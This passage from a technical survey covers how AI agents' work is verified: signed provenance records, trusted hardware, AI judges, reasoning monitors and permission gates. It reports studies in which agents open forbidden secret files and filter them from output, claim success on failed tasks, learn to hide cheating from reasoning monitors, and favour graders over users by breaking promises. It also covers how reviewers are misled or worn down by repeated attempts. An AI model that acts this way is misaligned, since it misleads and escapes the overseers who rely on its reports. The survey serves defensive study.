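The difference between the second and third levels matters for agents because the user supplies the commands that run as build steps, and the user may now be an agent. SLSA calls the strictest form of provenance "unforgeable". The requirement covers the record's contents as well as the signing key. As quoted in Legit Security's *SLSA Provenance Blog Series, Part 3*, the platform must itself generate or verify every field. Otherwise a build step could supply the words "tests passed", and the platform would sign them without checking them.

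SLSA describes forgery at level 3 as beyond most adversaries' capabilities. That judgement needs regular review when the adversary may be an AI agent, because agents have already escaped a container through a kernel flaw.

### A reward computed from a signed record

Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, applied the same separation to the rewards that agents earn in training. The agent works in a container with no route to the internet. The signer, which holds the private key, runs in another container on a network that the agent isn't on. The signed record contains four kinds of evidence:

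- **Commands.** The program that runs the agent's commands registers each one with the signer before it starts. Afterwards it adds the exit code, the output and a digest of every file in the workspace.
- **Network requests.** A relay signs each attempted request before answering it, and forwards none of them.
- **Forbidden files.** A sensor reports each time anything opens a listed file, as the operating system's kernel registers it.
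- **Final state.** At the end, the record takes in the state and logs of the services the agent worked with, which run in their own containers.

A verifier with no network connection then computes the reward from this record. It gives zero if the record is missing, altered or incomplete. It never reads the agent's transcript, and it checks what a command did rather than how it was worded. Anyone who holds the record can recompute the reward later.

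One task tests honest reporting. The agent writes a small library that comes with 17 tests, one of which fails for every correct solution, so an honest agent has to report that the tests failed. Claude Opus 5.5 earned the full reward in all 16 of its runs. On an earlier version, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored zero in all three of its runs because its work was poor, but in two of them it reported that the tests had failed, which the record confirmed. A grader that saw only the score could not have distinguished these honest failures from failed attempts to cheat.

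Another task tested credential rotation. The agent had to replace a leaked access key in a simulated cloud service without interrupting anything that used it. Its instructions prohibited opening two places that held other services' secrets, but it opened one of them in 11 of 24 runs. Ghosh then added a paragraph that repeated the rule at the point where agents usually broke it.

| Model | Opened a forbidden file | Same, with the rule repeated |
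|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The agents usually broke the rule by searching the whole project for leftover copies of the old key, often as a final check. The search opened every file, including the forbidden one. Some agents filtered that file out of the printed results, apparently taking "don't open" to mean "don't show". This looks more like carelessness than cheating, but a grader that examined only the finished key rotation would have missed the violation, and so would a check that searched the agent's commands for the file's name.

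The added paragraph also listed the files the agent could search and warned that filtering the results made no difference, so Ghosh can't say which part worked. The comparison covers a single task, with eight runs per model and version. Only Haiku's improvement is statistically significant on its own, and zero in 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. Ghosh is the study's only author, and Ghosh's company offers commercial licences for 18 unreleased tasks from the same set. The fall to zero therefore needs replication, but the 11 breaches are direct observations.

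### When the host may be the forger

Ghosh's design puts the signing key out of the agent's reach but leaves it with whoever runs the environment, who could sign a record of a run that never took place. A laboratory has little reason to deceive itself about its own training, but a company that sells an agent's decisions may have reason to deceive its customers. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats the host, whoever controls the machine, as the main adversary. A host can swap the model for a cheaper one, alter its inputs or invent its outputs. The paper cites cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for money.

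One defence is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operating system and owner are not supposed to be able to read or change. Through remote attestation, the hardware gives someone elsewhere evidence of what is running inside:

1. The manufacturer equips each chip with a private key and certifies the matching public key.
2. When a program loads into the protected area, the hardware computes a digest of it.
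3. The customer sends a fresh random number.
4. The hardware signs the program's digest together with that number.
5. The customer checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the digest with that of the program they expected. The random number shows that the host is not replaying an old answer.

The digest usually describes the program as it was loaded, so the attestation may look the same even if an agent later takes over a recorder inside the protected area. The recorder therefore still has to be separate from the agent.

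Many agents send their model requests to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the host runs only the software that connects the model to its tools. VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) is designed for this arrangement. Each agent has an identity document that names its model and tools and specifies how to verify each of them. The document's digest serves as the agent's identity. To authenticate an output, the host supplies a proof for every step, and the verifier checks both the proofs and whether the steps fit together.

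Grigor and colleagues use a notary for calls to the model. The host and the notary jointly set up the encrypted connection to the model's provider, so neither can complete it alone, but only the host sees the text. Afterwards, the notary signs a commitment that fixes the conversation's content without revealing it. The host can then disclose the model's answer while keeping its own password for the service hidden.

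In their tests, the first message typically took 15–80% longer than an ordinary call. By the 32nd message, calls took about two to eight times as long, because each request repeated the whole conversation. A relay inside trusted hardware added only 1–20%, but it handles the text unencrypted. Grigor and colleagues combined the two methods in a trading agent, using the relay for public price data and the notary for the model's decisions. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds if the relay handled the model's calls too. A mathematical proof of the model's computation would remove the need to trust hardware or a notary, but it took about 15 seconds per output for a network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a million times smaller than a modern language model.

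VET leaves the host some influence. The host could run the trading agent ten times, get ten genuine proofs and submit only the trade it prefers. It could also present an old proof as new, because the design does not yet guarantee freshness. If the host obtained the notary's key, it could forge any conversation.

### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

Attestation also fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, and Grigor and colleagues warn that trusted hardware remains vulnerable to this. In October 2025, academic researchers published two physical attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail. They attached inexpensive equipment between a server's processor and its memory, observed the encrypted traffic and recovered attestation keys. A host with such a key can produce a valid attestation for a program running on an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from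 the threats their products are meant to resist.

Attestation is better protection against an agent or a remote intruder than against a host with the machine in its own building, because only the host can attach equipment to it. A host that rents the machine from a large cloud provider has no physical access to the hardware, but its customers then have to trust the provider.

### True signatures on false or worthless content

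A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed certain data and, if the system around it is sound, that an event took place as recorded. It doesn't show that the information going into the record was true. A notarised transcript proves which price a data service returned, not that anyone would trade at that price. A signed camera image is still misleading if the agent has stuck a picture over the lens.

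While testing the reporting task, Ghosh found a harder case, in which code in the agent's workspace could replace the test program and print a passing summary. The record would accurately show the command and its output, but no test would have run. Ghosh changed the grader to reject runs in which workspace files replaced the test program, and to rerun the visible tests in a sealed environment. So even with an accurate record, the verifier had to repeat part of the work to find out what the output meant.

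A signature also doesn't make a weak test stronger. If the twelve date tests don't cover leap years, a signed record that all twelve passed doesn't show that the code handles leap years correctly.

### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

Signatures are secure only while certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. Grigor and colleagues explicitly assume that the host cannot break standard cryptography, an assumption that AI models are now testing.

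Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens a signature scheme called HAWK. HAWK's designers built it to withstand quantum computers, which could break many of today's schemes. According to *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK and then lets the attacker sign any message. The attack affected no system in use.

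In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that tests of unreleased models at each company had independently turned up flaws in some cryptography that the internet depends on for security. According to the statement, the public faces no immediate threat, and the flaws leave the new US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, unaffected. The companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. A day later, Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or said whether the findings weaken them or break them completely.

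Specialists have looked for the answer in the wording of an advisory that the US National Security Agency published on 2 December. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many signature systems use, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In the advisory, the agency tells organisations to look out for algorithms outside its approved lists, which omit these curves but allow larger ones. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified the larger curves and would be the same whether or not there was a new attack. British officials have confirmed that an undisclosed discovery affects cryptography in use, according to a news report quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, but they too see no immediate threat.

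If Valsorda is right, the designs described above are affected. The sample identity document in *VET Your Agent* gives the notary a key on one of these curves, P-256. Anyone able to carry out the attack could derive the notary's private key and sign conversations that never took place. Replacing the key would not be enough while verifiers still accepted the old one. Valsorda makes the same point about authentication in general, which is secure only once no vulnerable key is still trusted. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to change algorithms matters more than confidence in any one of them.

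Old records need separate protection because, once forgery becomes possible, a reader can't tell a signature made in 2025 from one that a forger made later and dated 2025. An attack on elliptic curves would not break hash functions such as SHA-256. If an outside party stored the log's latest digest before the attack became possible, that digest would still expose any later change to the entries it covers.

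## AI judges, monitors and the effect of training on them

Test suites and signed records cannot show whether a report answers its question or a web page is pleasant to use, so developers often leave these judgments to an AI judge, a language model that reads what an agent produced and returns a verdict. They also use monitors, which look for misconduct in what an agent does or writes. Even when a judge or monitor runs on a separate machine, the agent can still persuade it or be trained against it.

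### How an agent's words sway a judge

An AI judge receives one long text that usually contains the developer's instructions and criteria, the task and the agent's work, and often a transcript of the run. Any part of this text can affect the verdict. Unlike an ordinary grading program, a language model does not keep its rules separate from the data it grades.

An agent can therefore sway a judge without meaning to. If it wrongly believes it has finished and writes "all requirements met", the judge may take that sentence as evidence. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that rewriting agents' reasoning, without changing their actions or the results, raised judges' false positive rates by up to 90%.

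*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could spot false success, where an agent claims to have completed a task it failed. Judges were scored by AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5. On one benchmark, no combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the full correct specification of the task. Judges also rated runs worse when the agent admitted failure than when it failed and claimed success. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

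AI judges' error rates vary with the kind of work. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges misclassified 9–24% of runs in which agents operated Android phones. Error rates can also vary with the agent, according to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), so a judge tested on one agent may be wrong more often about another.

Suppose a judge passes 90% of one agent's successes and 10% of its failures. It then passes 58% of a second agent's runs. Correcting for the known errors puts the second agent's success rate at

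(0.58 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 60%.

But if the second agent writes more convincing reports, and the judge passes 40% of its failures, the true rate is

(0.58 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 36%.

The judge's verdicts alone can't distinguish these cases. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* therefore recommends auditing a random sample of each agent's runs.

In the EvilGenie study, GPT-5, acting as a judge, detected cheating better than held-back tests did, but the transcript-only judge in the BenchShield study did worse than chance. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-5 read code in which the cheating was visible.

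### Agents that judge their own progress

Developers increasingly run agents in loops where the agent makes a change, decides whether it was an improvement and starts again. This can lead to self-evaluation bias, in which a model rates its own work too favourably. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) compared self-evaluation with two alternatives.

Their agent edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator calculated the number of signups from properties of the site, such as its page size and the number of steps to register. It used the same simulated visitors each time, so luck could not make a harmful change look helpful. Each run had six cycles, and one of three evaluators decided whether to keep each change:

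- **The agent itself.** The loop kept any change that the agent reported as an improvement.
- **A stronger model.** This judge read the complete files, the latest changes and its own past verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions can reduce signups.
- **An oracle.** This program kept a change only if simulated signups rose.

The agent and the oracle ran in containers on separate networks with no route between them. Park and Choi checked this before every run with a canary, a secret string that the oracle served on its own network. First the trusted host machine fetched the string to show that the server was working. Then the agent's container tried to fetch it from the exact address and had to fail. They also checked that the agent could not read the oracle's records from its own file system. The run started only if every check passed. Scans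 of the agent's output and files after every cycle never found the string.

The site started with an average of 33.3 signups. The table gives averages over three runs per evaluator.

| Evaluator | Accepted changes that did not raise signups | Signups at the best point | Signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Oracle | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

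The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, so its claims gave no information about which changes helped. The stronger model was more critical, but it accepted 40% of the changes that did not help and rejected about 38% of those that did. In one case it approved a new heading section and a list of benefits as a clean change, and signups fell by 23 because the page had become too large.

On another task, the agent had to meet five requirements that anyone could check by reading the site's files. The same judge made no errors there, while the agent still accepted all its own changes. This suggests that the judge did poorly on the first task because it lacked information. It could measure the size of a page, but nothing it read showed how size affected signups.

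In a further test, the agent saw only whether the oracle had accepted each change, not the number of signups. The final average was 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. A check may therefore be able to guide an agent even if the agent learns very little about the check.

These results come from a small pilot with one agent model. The oracle's 0% is true by definition, since it accepts only changes that raise signups. Park and Choi also departed from their registered measure, which counted only changes with exactly no effect and would have shown no difference between the evaluators. The simulator was also imperfect, since it rewarded the agent for removing email verification. The judge had rejected that change for producing unverified signups, which may be closer to what a real business would decide.

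### Written reasoning as a witness

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this text can be useful to a monitor. On hard tasks, models built in the usual way need it as working memory, because they can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps without writing something down. On easier tasks, they often write out their reasoning anyway.

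Training normally rewards the final result, not the reasoning, so it puts less pressure on the model to make its reasoning look good. Models have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning before cheating. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* notes that having another model read the reasoning is often enough for simple detection tasks. Bercovich and colleagues' judge caught nearly twice as many cheats with the reasoning as without it.

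But the agent still writes this evidence itself. Korbak and colleagues warn that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety, because a model can do some of its thinking without writing it down. Future models might also deliberately hide their reasoning.

### How a monitor becomes a target

Suppose a developer uses a monitor of written reasoning to discourage cheating during training:

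1. The model attempts each task many times. Some attempts are honest, some cheat and say so in the reasoning, and a few cheat without saying so.
2. The monitor flags the open cheats, and the training system lowers their reward.
3. Training makes open cheating rarer. Honest work and concealed cheating both become more common.
4. The changed model makes the next round of attempts, and the process repeats.

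If concealed cheating earns more reward than honest work, it eventually becomes the dominant behavior, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier selection example. The monitor raises fewer flags whether the model has become honest or learned to hide its cheating, so the developer cannot tell from the monitor's output which has happened.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. The signs became rarer, but the model kept cheating. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on the dispute that followed, relays Josh Levy's objection that the monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could escape the penalty by leaving its intentions out of the text. Baker and colleagues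 had withheld the actions on purpose, to study the pressure on the reasoning alone. A monitor that saw both might have made honest work easier than cheating.

OpenAI proposed hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor during training and penalising only bad outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that this can still make the reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may learn to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces both.

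The pressure can arise even without a penalty. Korbak and colleagues point out that if developers read the reasoning to find exploitable tasks and then fix those tasks, cheats that the reasoning doesn't mention are more likely to survive from one training run to the next.

Models also learn to exploit judges that score finished work. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, scoring them with a judge that looked at source code and screenshots. The models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. A judge that had a program click through the page in a browser avoided this problem, and models trained with it did better on test tasks.

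Concealment may be partly reversible. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) argues that a model's reasoning can stay transparent under pressure from a monitor if training also rewards it for being informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried a similar reward to repair a small model that had been trained to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor. At the start, the monitor caught only 1.4% of the model's cheats.

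For each attempt, the method compares the probability of the output given the model's own reasoning with that output's average probability across all the reasoning sampled for the task. Reasoning that makes the output easier to predict earns a higher reward. A second term limits how far the model can change which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. Without this limit, the model could develop a private code. The repair training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade.

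After the repair, the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheats and wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest attempts, compared with 2.9% before. Simply rewarding longer reasoning raised detection to only 3.9%.

### A model that came to favour its grader

A model can also learn to act on its beliefs about what the grader wants. This is hard to detect while the grader rewards what people want, because a model that follows the grader then behaves like one that follows its users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing models' beliefs. This is the OpenAI and Apollo Research experiment mentioned earlier, in which o3 favoured its grader.

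One copy of a model was trained on thousands of invented documents in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones. A second copy was trained on documents with these preferences reversed. If each copy adopts the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader and not merely guessing that users share the grader's preference, because in both sets of documents users prefer the other style.

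Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents put two of the other authorities in conflict, the results changed much less over the run.

Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

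| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot kept its promise most reliably when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only when it held that belief would have thought it more honest than the early snapshot.

The evidence is limited because the snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend was also weak or mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why. They tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it usually identified the right authority. But on three of four evaluations, it failed to show that the model trained to please users preferred them to the grader.

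Reading the reasoning would not always reveal such a model. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding from the training of Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes in which neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

### Keeping some monitors out of training

A common proposal is to reserve some monitors for evaluation and never let their output affect the reward. Meek and colleagues did this with their activation detector. MacDermott (2025) explains the reasoning with a hypothetical example in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*.

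Suppose 10% of the models a developer could train are aligned, meaning they pursue the aims their developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass. If the developer penalises failing the test during training, training will probably make that small change to the misaligned models. Nearly every model then passes, but still only about 10% are aligned.

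Suppose the developer uses the test only after training and discards the models that fail. Of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

Discarding models is also a form of selection, though a weaker one. The 50% figure holds however many models the developer discards, if each new one is an independent draw. In practice, developers use what failed to decide what to try next. Over many rounds, this search can favour training methods whose faults the test misses. MacDermott accepts that people don't search at random, but argues that overfitting is much less of a problem when a test is used this way than when models are trained on it directly.

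The rule also requires developers to train more models. In the example, only 180 models in 1,000 pass, so a developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does. The rule also depends on having a good test and enough aligned models. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to only about 2%.

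A held-out monitor also has to make different mistakes from the monitors used in training. Two language models reading the same transcript may both accept the same false claim, so training against one can make the other unreliable too. Højmark and colleagues' results raise another problem, because a model that acts on its beliefs about graders could guess what a held-out monitor looks for without having trained against it.

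### The case for training on detected cheating

When developers ignore known cheating, training rewards it. In the Qwen Team's training data, runs in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs. The team therefore penalised this behaviour, using a monitor that checked the agent's commands, network requests and file access. An AI reviewer regularly inspected new runs for other shortcuts and added any it found to the monitor's list.

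On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of runs that passed with flagged cheating averaged 28.57% without the penalty and 0.56% with it. The share that passed without any flag rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. However, the same monitor that shaped the training also scored the result, so any cheating it missed counted as clean. A held-out monitor would have shown how much of the gain was real. The monitor read actions, which are harder to disguise than stated intentions, so a real improvement is more plausible here than in Baker and colleagues' set-up.

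*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes other encouraging results, though its author had an AI model fill in experimental details. Anthropic researchers trained a model to hide flaws in code from monitors. The model learned to evade a code monitor and a reasoning monitor when it faced each alone, but its reasoning did not help it evade both at once. In a study by the research group FAR, a model trained against a weak lie detector learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. With a detector that caught over 80% of lies, or with tighter limits on how far training could change the model, it lied less than 25% of the time.

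*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* gives a condition for when training against a monitor that detects scheming is worth the risk. A schemer is a model that deceives its developers to pursue its own aims. Suppose a training process has a 30% chance of producing an aligned model, a 60% chance of producing a schemer that the monitor detects, and a 10% chance of producing one that it misses. If training against the monitor only eliminates the detectable schemers, the other two outcomes remain in a 3 to 1 ratio, so the chance of an undetected schemer rises from 10% to 25%.

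To avoid this increase, training must also improve the ratio of aligned models to undetected schemers by a factor of at least

1 + 0.6 / 0.3 = 3.

Here that means a ratio of 9 to 1, which brings the chance of an undetected schemer back to 10%. Estimating the real factor would take several monitors that fail independently, and one commenter on the post doubts that developers have enough of them. Another commenter thinks training is reasonable for frequent faults that each do little harm, because developers gain little from seeing the same failure repeatedly. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also favours training out reward hacking more than training out scheming, and says developers who catch a model scheming should probably not deploy it.

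## Gates that decide before the agent acts

A gate allows or blocks an agent's action before it takes effect. A judge that reviews a finished run can lower the agent's score, but it can't restore a deleted database or recall a password the agent has sent to a stranger.

A gate must cover every path to the action. If an agent can reach a customer database through both an approved tool and the command line, a gate on the tool alone doesn't protect the database. The surest way to close the other paths is to give only the gate the credential the action needs, such as the database password, so that the agent can't get into the database by going around the gate.

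A gate also has to fail closed. *The verification.\* Constraint Family* (Krausz, 2026), a draft specification, applies this to agents that act on factual claims, such as one about to file a report with a regulator. A verifier issues a signed receipt that records how well the evidence supports the claim, and the gate recomputes the decision from the receipt's contents. The agent must halt if the receipt is missing, malformed or expired. It must also halt if the claim looks well supported but the verifier never tested it against adversarial input.

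Written instructions don't do the same job as a gate, because they work only if the agent follows them. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave coding agents tasks that tempted them to send forbidden requests to a simulated service. Only some had a file of rules. In 90 runs, a simple filter with no AI model in it stood between the agents and the service. Agents tried to send forbidden requests in five of those runs, three without the rules file and two with it, and the filter blocked all 11 requests. Without the filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. One agent made all the blocked requests, and there were too few attempts to show whether the rules file changed behaviour.

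### An agent asks to release code

Suppose the agent has repaired the date function and wants to release the new version to customers. The company builds its releases from a main branch, the official copy of the code. Three controls each remove one way of releasing code that nobody has properly checked:

- **A protected branch.** Without protection, the agent could put its change straight into the main branch. With it, the agent has to open a pull request, a proposal that others can review. Microsoft's *Branch protections rules and review requirements* notes that organisations often require approving reviews and passing builds or tests before anyone can merge a change.
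- **A build system the agent can't edit.** Otherwise the agent could switch off the tests or package different code from what the reviewers read. The build system also holds the key for publishing releases.
- **A second person's approval.** Otherwise the agent could approve its own pull request. The approver needs an account that the agent can't use.

The agent could still get approval for a harmless change and then add something else. GitHub advises those worried about this to cancel existing approvals when the code changes. Stacklok's *Branch Protection* describes a related rule, under which someone other than the person who made the latest change must approve it.

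An agent running under an account exempt from required pull requests would skip review altogether. GitHub (2021) introduced a setting that lets administrators grant this exemption to chosen people and teams, and suggested automated processes as one use.

### Complete mediation and separation of duty

These controls follow rules that are about fifty years old. One is complete mediation, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines as checking every access to every object. Anderson had already required that a reference monitor always be invoked, and complete mediation extends that requirement to start-up, recovery and maintenance, when systems often relax their checks. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed. A gate that accepts an approval given before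 the latest edit is reusing an earlier result in this way.

Their principle of separation of privilege requires two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident or deception is enough. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way. In the release example, one key is a passing build and the other is a person's approval.

They also preferred to list what is permitted and refuse everything else. If someone leaves a legitimate action off that list, a user soon complains, whereas a system that lists forbidden actions instead will allow any that someone forgot to include, and perhaps nobody notices.

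In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson published a model for protecting the integrity of business records. Users may change protected data only through certified procedures, each of which must leave the data in a valid state. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it, a rule known as separation of duty.

For the release, the protected data is the version customers receive, and the procedure is the build and publishing process. The agent may ask for that process to run on its change but can't alter the process or its own entry in the list. The engineer who certifies the process can't use it to publish releases. The agent's change counts as untrusted input, so the process must either accept it as valid or reject it, whatever it contains.

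### What the approver sees

Suppose an agent writes "Fixed the leap-year bug, all tests pass" in its summary, but its change also deletes old customer records. If the person approving the release reads only the summary, the agent controls all the evidence behind that decision. The approver needs to see the changed lines and the build system's own record of the test results.

Automated approvers can have the same weakness. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a feature in which a second model decides whether the agent has met a goal and can stop. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that this model can't run commands or read files and judges only what appears in the conversation. An agent could satisfy a goal such as "Finish the project" just by claiming to have finished.

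People also stop reading when a system asks too often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness. To test for it, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one of the prompts with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is what we would expect from approval fatigue, though developers might be more careful with their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts.

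A second approval adds little if the person giving it doesn't examine the command. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and the testers refused only six of the 116 it missed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the reviewer stopped alone.

### Automatic permission review

In August 2026 Anthropic made this reviewer, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system sorts actions:

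1. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead, as do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without review, because the user can inspect them later in the project's history.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a language model that allows or blocks it.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so the agent can't persuade it that the user implicitly agreed. But the reviewer also has no way to check whether the agent looked up the number of a job it wants to cancel or made it up. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and tool outputs, the reviewer got worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. When the reviewer received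 only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews its requests to do anything outside it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the agent's visible updates and tool output, but not its hidden reasoning. This gives it more context than Anthropic's reviewer has, but also gives the agent more opportunity to persuade it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and AI systems attacking the reviewer found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

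The table collects the published error rates. Where a test included only dangerous actions, there is no rate for wrongly blocked ones.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | – | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | – |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
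| Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | – |
| Codex | Synthetic attacks through planted instructions | 0.7% | – |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products. The 17% is nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. The 0.7% for Codex covers three kinds of attack. Including destructive deletions and data tampering raises it to 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues considered many of those misses too minor to matter.

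*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, reported far worse figures. It gave Claude Code requests that deliberately left the scope or the risk unclear, and auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. These requests were much harder than ordinary work, but part of the failure came from the design. The reviewer did not check edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. When the expected command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing a file, so the gate did not provide complete mediation. Even among the actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

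Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about the code it protects, and the miss rate on attacks designed by Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned a test of planted instructions, in which no attack succeeded against its models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without the checks. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that a gate helps, because automatic review cut the success rate of attacks on it from 19.03% to 5.83%.

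Miss rates apply to each attempt, so persistence matters. If a gate misses 17% of dangerous actions and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%.

Both products interrupt an agent after three refusals in a row, but an approved action resets the count. Claude Code also stops after 20 refusals in a session, but at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed about 98% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a reviewer that refuses one command will probably refuse a similar one. Even so, 20 is a high limit for an agent that keeps trying to do something irreversible.

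### Judging what a command does

A gate that reads the action may still not know its effect. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, a command that normally deletes temporary build files. What it really deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same words can remove the source code and its entire history. Their system, Caper, runs each command before deciding on it:

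1. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command, records what changes and holds back the output.
3. A language model compares a short report of the effects with the user's task.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroys a file, and paired each with a harmless twin that has the same request and command. Without the report of effects, the approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, those figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. Asking the model to predict the effects from the files reduced harm further, to 3.9%, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

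Another system in the comparison showed the agent its changes after each command and relied on it to undo any damage. Harm remained in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks, mostly because the agent did not undo anything.

### Delay, refusals and users who switch the gate off

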